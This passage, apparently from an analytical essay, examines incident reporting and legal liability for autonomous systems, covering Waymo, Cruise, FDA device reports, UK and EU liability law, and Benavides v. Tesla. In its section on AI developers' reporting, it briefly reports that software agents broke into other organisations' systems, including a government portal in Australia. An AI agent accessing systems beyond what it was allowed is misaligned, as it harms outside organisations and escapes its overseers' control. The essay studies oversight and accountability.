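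Measuring how much the cars improved requires knowing how often they met a stopped school bus. NHTSA requested that figure in its *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025), along with video of each incident and the criteria by which a remote worker could let a car proceed. The figure would also help test Waymo's belief, reported in Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025), that its updated cars did better than human drivers around school buses. But the public cannot do the calculation because, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026), the opening document for the query marks even the total number of incidents as confidential.

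The school district noticed within days that violations were continuing, while NHTSA took almost a year to open its query. NHTSA can take much longer to check a recall. *Recall 19V-293 Post Remedy Failures* (2025), its file on another query, shows that the agency began examining reported failures after a 2019 recall only in June 2025. A regulator could instead set a date for checking each software fix when the maker files the recall, and require the maker to report incidents and encounters until then.

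### What Cruise left out

Cruise, a robotaxi company mostly owned by General Motors, did not properly report a serious failure by one of its cars. On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and knocked her into the path of a driverless Cruise car. The car ran over her and stopped. It did not detect that she was underneath, so it then tried to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet.

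The U.S. Attorney's Office, Northern District of California's *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation* describes what Cruise told NHTSA. On a video call the morning after the crash, employees gave a summary that left out the dragging. They tried to play a video, but technical problems kept the part showing the dragging from playing. That afternoon Cruise filed a written report that also left out the dragging, although the report had to cover what happened after the crash. Cruise gave NHTSA a copy of the full video the same day, but did not correct its account in its ten-day report.

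NHTSA found the omission by watching the video, which is a good argument for requiring raw records as well as a company's description of them. Cruise later added details to its reports on four other crashes, so this omission was apparently not the only one.

Cruise paid a $1.5 million penalty to NHTSA and a $500,000 criminal fine. It also had to report its mileage, software updates and traffic violations to NHTSA, and meet the agency every quarter. The fines were small for a company that had spent billions of dollars. California suspended its driverless permits within weeks of the crash, which probably hurt far more, and General Motors stopped funding the robotaxis in December 2024. The risk of losing a permit therefore gives a company more reason not to hide a crash than the risk of a fine does.

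However, a severe penalty for a crash can encourage operators to hide it. Regulators can reduce this risk by treating an honest report much more leniently than a false one, as the FAA does with pilots. When a Waymo struck a child near a school in Santa Monica in January 2026, the company reported that the child had minor injuries, according to NHTSA. The agency rightly opened an investigation, but Waymo kept its permits.

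### Reports about medical devices

The FDA collects reports about medical devices in a public database called MAUDE. A maker normally has 30 days to report that its device may have contributed to a death or serious injury, or has malfunctioned in a way that could do so if it happened again. Hospitals and nursing homes have ten working days to report a death to the FDA and the maker, or a serious injury to the maker. Doctors and patients may report voluntarily. A report does not establish that the device caused the harm.

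For years the FDA let some makers report device malfunctions in summaries that the public could not see. Kaiser Health News found in 2019 that the public database held 84 reports of injuries or malfunctions involving surgical staplers for 2016, while the hidden one held nearly 10,000 malfunction reports. A surgeon who checked the public records would have thought staplers far more reliable than they were. The FDA then ended the programme and released the old reports.

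The best-known study of surgical robots, *Adverse Events in Robotic Surgery* (Alemzadeh, Raman and colleagues, 2016), is now mainly of historical interest. It analysed 10,624 reports to the FDA from 2000 to 2013, including 144 deaths, 1,391 injuries and 8,061 malfunctions, such as pieces of broken instruments falling into patients and electrical sparks burning tissue. Surgeons controlled these robots directly, so the study is not evidence about robots that make their own decisions.

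Newer evidence concerns devices that use AI, most of which analyse images or other measurements. *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Medical Devices* (2025), in *JAMA Health Forum*, covers 950 devices that the FDA had authorised. Sixty of them had 182 recalls between them, about 43% of which came within a year of authorisation. The most common reason was errors in diagnosis or measurement. The early recalls suggest that testing before sale missed faults that ordinary use soon exposed, but they also show makers correcting those faults. A device with no recalls may still have made mistakes that nobody noticed.

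Unnoticed mistakes are a particular problem for AI. If a program misses a stroke on a scan, the doctor may miss it too and not know there is anything to report. Babic, Cohen and colleagues (2025) concluded in *A General Framework for Governing Marketed AI/ML Medical Devices* that the FDA's reporting system was not good enough to assess the safety of AI devices. The system relies on someone seeing a particular device fail on a particular occasion, so it may miss a program that slowly becomes less accurate as a hospital's patients change. Hospitals could find these errors by checking a random sample of the program's results against what later happened to the patients.

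### Why a count is not a rate

Reports of failures are hard to interpret. *As AI enters the operating room, reports arise of botched surgeries and misidentified body parts*, a Reuters investigation from February 2026, examined TruDi, a system that shows surgeons where their instruments are during sinus operations. In the roughly three years before the maker added AI, the FDA received unconfirmed reports of seven malfunctions and one injury. Over about the next four years, it received at least 100 reports of malfunctions and other adverse events, and at least ten people were injured. The company that now owns TruDi said there was no credible evidence that the system or its AI had caused any injury.

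The yearly number of reports rose about ninefold, from 2.7 to 25. Whether the device became more dangerous is a separate question, because the expected number of reports is

$$R = n \times p \times q,$$

where $n$ is the number of operations, $p$ the chance of a problem in each one and $q$ the share of problems that someone reports. If surgeons used TruDi nine times as often, reports would rise ninefold with no change in its safety. Lawsuits and press coverage could also raise $q$. The reports justify an investigation, but they do not show that AI made the operations more dangerous.

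Alemzadeh and colleagues could calculate a rate because they had estimates of how many robotic operations took place. Reports rose steeply as robots became popular, but reported injuries and deaths stayed at roughly 83 per 100,000 operations. The count alone would have made the robots seem to be getting worse. The rate is probably too low because it leaves out injuries and deaths that hospitals and manufacturers failed to report.

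A fall in reported problems can also mislead. If reports about a care home's robot drop from ten a month to two, the robot may have improved, staff may have stopped using it, or a manager may have made reporting unpleasant. The home can tell which happened only if it also logs how often staff use the robot and sometimes checks for problems itself.

### How soon AI developers report

Makers of software agents record much of what their agents do, but the records may go unread. In 2026, agents from leading developers got into other organisations' systems several times, and in at least one case the target announced the break-in before the developer realised its own agents were responsible.

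The delay was longer in an Australian case. OpenAI learned in August of a June intrusion into a government portal, and told the government on 10 September. Depending on the exact dates, OpenAI took one to three months to find out and another 10 to 40 days to tell the government. Until then, the government could not check what the intruder had seen or changed, unless it had noticed the intrusion itself.

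Current laws set very different deadlines for reporting failures.

| Rule | What must be reported | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| US aviation | an accident | immediately |
| NHTSA's crash order | a serious crash of a self-driving car | five days (one day in 2023) |
| FDA device rules | a death or serious injury | usually 30 days for the maker |
| California's SB 53 | a "critical safety incident" with a frontier model | 15 days, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger |
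| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | a safety incident with a frontier model | 72 hours |
| EU AI Act, once its high-risk rules apply | a serious incident with a high-risk system | 15 days, 10 for a death, 2 for serious disruption of critical infrastructure |

OpenAI would have missed a 72-hour deadline whatever day in August it found out, and would have met a 15-day deadline only if it found out on or after 26 August. But neither state's law is likely to have helped Australia. California's definition of a critical safety incident mostly covers deaths, injuries and catastrophic risks, so an intrusion that hurt nobody may not count. The report would also go to a Californian agency. Many data-breach laws cover intrusions, but they generally require the organisation whose data was exposed to report them, and that organisation may not know that anything has happened.

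Developers have some good reasons to delay reporting. An early account may be wrong, and publishing a weakness before it is fixed could help attackers. Neither justifies keeping the affected organisation waiting for weeks, since a developer can warn it privately and send a fuller account later. NHTSA used a similar two-stage system in 2023, requiring one report within a day and another after ten days.

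Reporting deadlines generally run from when a company learns of an incident, so a company that seldom examines its agents' logs can comply with the law and still report an incident months after it happened. A shorter deadline would therefore not have shortened the longer part of the Australian delay. Lawmakers could also set a deadline for examining the logs, such as one week for any agent that can reach outside systems. Developers would have to use software to examine most of the logs.

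## Who answers when a machine causes harm

Logs and reports can show what went wrong, but someone still has to answer for it. The victim needs compensation, someone has to remove the cause, and the public needs an honest account of what happened. A law can do one of these well and the others badly. Perlo and colleagues imagine an autonomous surgical robot that removes a healthy organ by mistake, and ask whom to blame and how to collect damages. The party at fault may not be the one who pays the damages.

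### The responsibility gap

Some philosophers think that nobody would be to blame. Andreas Matthias made the argument in *The responsibility gap* (2004), and Robert Sparrow applied a version of it to autonomous weapons in *Killer Robots* (2007). Put together, it goes roughly like this:

1. A person is to blame for a harm only if she had enough control over its cause and could have foreseen it.
2. The maker of a learning machine does not write the rules the machine follows. The machine picks them up from data or experience, so the maker cannot predict what it will do in a particular case.
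3. The person who switches it on cannot predict this either, and often cannot step in.
4. The machine is not to blame. Sparrow argued that it makes sense to hold something responsible only if it can suffer punishment, which a machine can't.
5. So nobody is to blame for some harms, even though a person who did the same thing would be.

Matthias thought it unrealistic to give up learning machines, so he concluded that society faces a responsibility gap that its traditional ideas cannot close. Sparrow concluded that using autonomous weapons is unethical, because a just war requires someone to be responsible for the deaths.

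The argument depends on how much a person has to foresee to deserve blame. The owner of a dog that has bitten before can foresee that it may bite somebody again, even if she cannot predict whom. Similarly, a robot maker may know from tests that its robot fails to detect about one person in 1,000, without knowing which person. If foreseeing the kind of harm is enough for blame, the maker can be to blame even if premise 2 is true. Matthias was especially concerned with machines that keep learning in use, but many current models change only when their makers update them, so a maker can at least test the version it sells.

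One view is that makers and deployers choose to accept the uncertainty. A company that releases a robot it cannot fully predict takes a risk with other people's safety, and is to blame if the risk was unreasonable. If the risk was reasonable, an injury is more like a rare side effect of a good vaccine, and perhaps nobody deserves blame. This view seems mostly right, but it leaves open who should pay the victim's medical bills when the risk was reasonable.

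Another reply, suggested in *Bridging the Responsibility Gap in Automated Warfare* (Champagne and Tonkens, 2015), is for a sufficiently senior person to agree in advance to answer for whatever an autonomous weapon does. Her promise can't make her guilty of something she neither did nor foresaw, but it can make her accountable, in the sense that she would be obliged to explain, pay or resign.

People who want somebody to deserve punishment will find this unsatisfying. John Danaher warned in *Robots, law and the retribution gap* (2016) that they may then look for a scapegoat.

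### Blame that falls on the nearest person

Madeleine Clare Elish's concern in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019) was almost the opposite of Matthias's gap. She argued that blame for an automated system's failure tends to fall on the nearest person, even if that person had little control. She called this a "moral crumple zone" because the person absorbs the blame and protects the reputation of the technology and its maker, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs an impact and protects the people inside.

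One of Elish's cases is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. A valve stuck open, but a light on the control panel showed only that the system had sent a signal to close it. Much of the blame went to the operators, who had relied on misleading instruments.

The Tempe crash fits her account only in part. The Uber operator pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation. Prosecutors had decided in 2019 that they had no basis for charging Uber. The operator could have stopped the car if she had been watching the road, so she was not just a scapegoat. But Uber had removed safeguards that might have prevented the crash.

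Matthias's gap and Elish's crumple zone can occur together. If no one at a company foresaw a failure, the person standing next to the machine may be the only one left to blame.

### A broken hip on a hospital ward

Suppose a hospital robot delivering meal trays knocks over a patient with a walking frame as she leaves a bathroom, and she breaks her hip. A recent update had made the robot's AI model slower to recognise people behind walking frames. The robot maker had tested the update only in an empty corridor. The integrator, the firm that installed the robot, had set its speed above the manual's recommended level because the hospital wanted meals to arrive hot. The one nurse nearby was looking after 14 patients and pressed the stop button a second too late. The patient's losses come to $400,000.

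| Party | What would have prevented the fall | Evidence it holds | Ability to pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model maker | testing the update on people with walking frames | training data, test results | full amount |
| Robot maker | holding the update back until it had tested it properly | sensor logs, software versions | full amount, through insurance |
| Integrator | setting a lower speed | speed settings, installation records | $40,000 |
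| Hospital | a different route or more staff | rotas, complaints, corridor video | full amount, through insurance |
| Nurse | pressing the button a second sooner | her memory | almost nothing |

There is no responsibility gap here, because the three firms and the hospital could all have foreseen a fall like this one, even though nobody foresaw this particular fall. The nurse had the least control, but investigators who start with the last few seconds will examine her actions first.

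Liu holds that "responsibility must follow control", which rightly excludes the nurse. But the principle gives no way to divide responsibility among the others, any of whom could have prevented the fall. The integrator could have done so most easily, by changing one setting, but it has the least money of the four. Applying the principle also requires the traceable records Liu proposes, because the patient cannot show who controlled what without evidence held by the organisations she may want to sue.

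Liu also opposes "undifferentiated joint liability", preferring duties in proportion to what each firm controls. As a rule for compensation, this could hurt the patient. Suppose a court holds the integrator 40% responsible and the model maker, robot maker and hospital 20% each. The integrator owes $160,000 but can pay only $40,000. If each pays only its own share, the patient receives

$$3 \times \$80{,}000 + \$40{,}000 = \$280{,}000.$$

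Under joint liability she can collect the full $400,000, and the other three have to cover the missing $120,000. They can still use Liu's principle to divide the bill among themselves. The principle therefore works better for sharing costs between organisations than for deciding whom a victim may sue.

Liu would also tie each firm's duties to the control it "exercises", which could reward a firm for choosing not to exercise control. A robot maker that could check speed settings remotely might decide not to, so that it could say it had no control over them. A firm's responsibility should depend on the control it could reasonably have had.

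### Britain names a company in advance

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires a company to take general responsibility for how a self-driving car drives before the government can authorise the car for use on the road. This company, called the "authorised self-driving entity", may be the carmaker or the software developer. It must be of good repute and have enough money to meet its obligations.

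While the car drives itself, the person in the driving seat is a "user-in-charge". Prosecutors cannot charge her with offences that arise from how the car drives, such as speeding, though she remains responsible for matters like insurance. This largely answers Elish's worry. But the car may prompt her to take over, and she loses her protection if she doesn't do so within a set period. She could still be blamed after a bad handover, when Bainbridge would expect her to perform worst.

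A regulator can fine the company, order it to correct a problem, or suspend or withdraw the authorisation, but the company does not face the criminal charges a driver would. Withholding safety information from the regulator or giving it false information is a crime, with heavier penalties if this leads to a death or serious injury.

Under an earlier law, from 2018, if an insured car injures someone while driving itself, the insurer compensates the victim and can then recover the money from whoever was at fault. The victim has to show that the car caused the accident, but not which company or line of code was responsible. The 2024 Act also provides for inspectors who investigate incidents to find causes rather than assign blame, much as the NTSB does.

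The scheme is not yet fully in operation. In 2025 the government was aiming for the second half of 2027, so there are no results to judge it by. It also doesn't cover driver-assistance systems, whose drivers remain responsible at all times. But the Act makes it an offence to market such a system in a way likely to make people think it can drive itself.

### The EU makes defects easier to prove

The EU's revised Product Liability Directive, adopted in 2024, replaces rules from 1985. Governments have until 9 December 2026 to write it into national law, and it covers only products that reach the market after that date. A robot sold in November 2026 stays under the old rules even if it injures someone in 2030, unless somebody has substantially modified it. If a government misses the deadline, victims may be unable to rely on the new rules, because people generally cannot enforce a directive directly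 against a private company.

The directive treats software, including AI models supplied over the internet, as a product. The patient with the broken hip could therefore sue the robot maker, and also the model maker if the model was defective. If both are liable, she can claim the full amount from either. Makers are also liable for faults in updates they control and for failing to supply updates needed for safety. If a maker is outside the EU, the victim can usually sue its importer or representative in the EU.

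She does not have to prove that anyone was careless, but she does have to prove a defect, an injury and a link between them. The directive makes this easier in several ways:

- If she shows that her claim is plausible, a court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence.
- If the company fails to disclose it, the court presumes that the product was defective.
- If the technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the court presumes a defect or a causal link that she has shown to be likely.

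The company can try to rebut these presumptions. It can also escape liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect, given the scientific and technical knowledge of the time. This defence could reopen the responsibility gap, because a company may argue that nobody could have predicted what its model learned. But the test is whether anyone could have discovered the defect, so the company's own ignorance is no excuse. In the hospital example, the defence should fail, because a few runs with a walking frame would have exposed the problem.

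The directive does little about careless users, so it is easier to prove that a robot was defective than that a hospital used it badly. The patient's claim that the hospital had too few staff still depends on national law, which usually requires her to prove fault. The European Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive in 2022 to help with such claims. It would have given victims access to evidence about high-risk AI systems and, under certain conditions, let courts presume that a defendant's fault had caused the system's output. In February 2025 the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement.

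Only individuals can claim under the revised directive, and only for death, injury and certain damage to property or data. The directive excludes property used solely for work and data used even partly for work. If a software agent corrupts a hospital's records, the hospital has to rely on its contract or other law.

### Benavides v. Tesla

American courts mostly assign responsibility after harm occurs. On 25 April 2019, George McGee's Tesla Model S ran a stop sign in Key Largo, Florida, at about 62 mph. It hit a parked car, which struck two people standing beside it. Naibel Benavides Leon, 22, died, and her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo, was severely injured. McGee was using Autopilot, which steers and controls speed but requires the driver to watch the road. He had dropped his phone and was reaching for it.

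The U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida's *Omnibus Order on Motion for Summary Judgment and Daubert Motions* (2025) sets out facts that helped each side. McGee was pressing the accelerator, which overrode Autopilot's 45 mph limit on that road. About 66 seconds before the crash, the dashboard had warned him that the cruise control would not brake. He accepted that watching for stop signs was his job.

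But the car had detected the stop sign, a pedestrian and the parked vehicle, and it did not brake or sound an alarm. Tesla's manual said that the steering feature was only for highways and limited-access roads, yet the car let McGee use it on a two-lane rural road. He had also received 23 "strikeouts" for inattentive driving in three months of ownership. He often pulled over, put the car into park and then back into drive, and continued using Autopilot. Tesla recorded this misuse but did not significantly restrict him.

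An expert for the victims agreed that McGee was better placed than Tesla to avoid the crash in the last five seconds before it happened. Tesla was arguably better placed over the previous three months, because it had a record of his behaviour and could have locked him out for longer. Who had control therefore depends on the period considered, and under a rule that covers only the final seconds, the driver will nearly always be held responsible.

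In August 2025 the jury found McGee 67% responsible and Tesla 33%. It put the victims' losses at $129 million, of which Tesla owed about $42.6 million, and added $200 million in punitive damages, according to Reuters (2025). McGee had already settled with the victims and was not a defendant. Under joint liability, the victims could have claimed the whole $129 million from Tesla.

In February 2026 the trial judge refused to overturn the verdict, saying the evidence "more than supports" it (Insurance Journal, *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash*, 2026). Tesla appealed, and on 9 November it was still urging the federal appeals court to throw out the verdict (Curley, *Tesla Asks 11th Circ. To Vacate $243M Fatal Crash Verdict*, 2026). The court does not appear to have ruled by the end of November.

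Tesla (2025) argued after the trial that Florida law allows no punitive damages in this case, or at most three times the compensatory damages, which would be about $128 million. If the appeals court removes the punitive damages, the victims will get $42.6 million from Tesla, less than the $60 million settlement they offered and Tesla refused (Fortune, 2025).

### Whether the verdict will make cars safer

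The U.S. Chamber of Commerce and other business groups argue in *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026) that the $243 million verdict against Tesla will discourage innovation. The victims had said the car should have kept Autopilot off unsuitable roads, watched the driver with a camera, and braked for hazards outside its lane. The Chamber replies that none of these features was standard in 2019, and that a company should not pay more because it offered some safety technology but not all of it. An association of plaintiffs' lawyers answers that liability gives companies a reason to build safer products (Curley, 2026, *Plaintiffs Bar Says $243M Tesla Verdict Doesn't Hurt Innovation*).

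The Chamber is right about braking, because a car that brakes for objects outside its lane will sometimes brake unnecessarily and risk being hit from behind. Its argument is much weaker when applied to a limit on where Autopilot works. Federal investigators had recommended such a limit after an earlier fatal Tesla crash in 2016, and the trial judge cited an expert's evidence that Tesla had the technology to impose one. The limit also would not have restricted Autopilot on the roads for which Tesla had designed it.

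A better objection is that punitive damages are unpredictable. In February 2025 a Florida appeals court ruled them out against Tesla over another Autopilot crash, finding that the system was "state-of-the-art" and met all industry and regulatory standards. Six months later a federal jury applying Florida law awarded $200 million in punitive damages. The Benavides judge had more evidence, including what Tesla knew, but a company deciding how much to spend on safety would struggle to predict either result.

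Liability was also slow, with the verdict coming more than six years after the crash. By then, an NHTSA investigation had found that Autopilot did too little to keep drivers attentive, and Tesla had recalled the cars in December 2023. One of the victims' experts thought the recall remedy would probably have prevented this crash by suspending McGee from Autopilot. The remedy was not a complete success, since NHTSA later counted 20 crashes after it, but the cars received it well before the verdict.

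The case did much more for public explanation. Thadani and Siddiqui's *Tesla said it didn’t have key data in a fatal crash* reports that Tesla said it did not have important crash data until a hacker working for the victims recovered it from a chip in the car. Tesla then told the court that it had the data after all. A patient with a broken hip could rarely afford that kind of help, so the EU's rule that a court presumes a defect if a company withholds evidence would help her a great deal. The public might also have learned far less if Tesla had accepted the $60 million settlement, which would have ended the case before trial.

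Benavides and Angulo were also better placed to recover damages than most people injured in Autopilot crashes, because they were bystanders. Marquette University Law School's *Jury Awards $242 Million in First Verdict Against Tesla* (2025) notes that most of the fatal crashes killed the drivers. In most states, a driver who was 67% at fault would recover nothing from Tesla, even if the car had the same defect.

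| | Britain's scheme for self-driving cars | EU directive | Benavides v. Tesla |
|---|---|---|---|
| For the victim | the insurer pays first | full compensation from any liable maker, with easier proof | a large award, still unpaid while the appeal continues |
| For prevention | a regulator can order changes or withdraw authorisation | makers bear the cost of defects | a strong but late and unpredictable penalty |
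| For public explanation | inspectors look for causes without assigning blame | evidence goes to the victim's lawyers, and courts protect trade secrets | evidence came out at a public trial |

Paying victims quickly can make an explanation less likely. If the Key Largo crash had happened in Britain, McGee's compulsory insurance would have had to cover the victims' injuries in full, because British law sets no limit on that cover. The victims would then have had little reason to spend years suing Tesla, and the 23 strikeouts might never have become public. So where insurers pay first, somebody else needs the power to obtain the logs and publish the findings. Britain's inspectors would do this for self-driving cars, but nobody has that role in the case of the patient with the broken hip.
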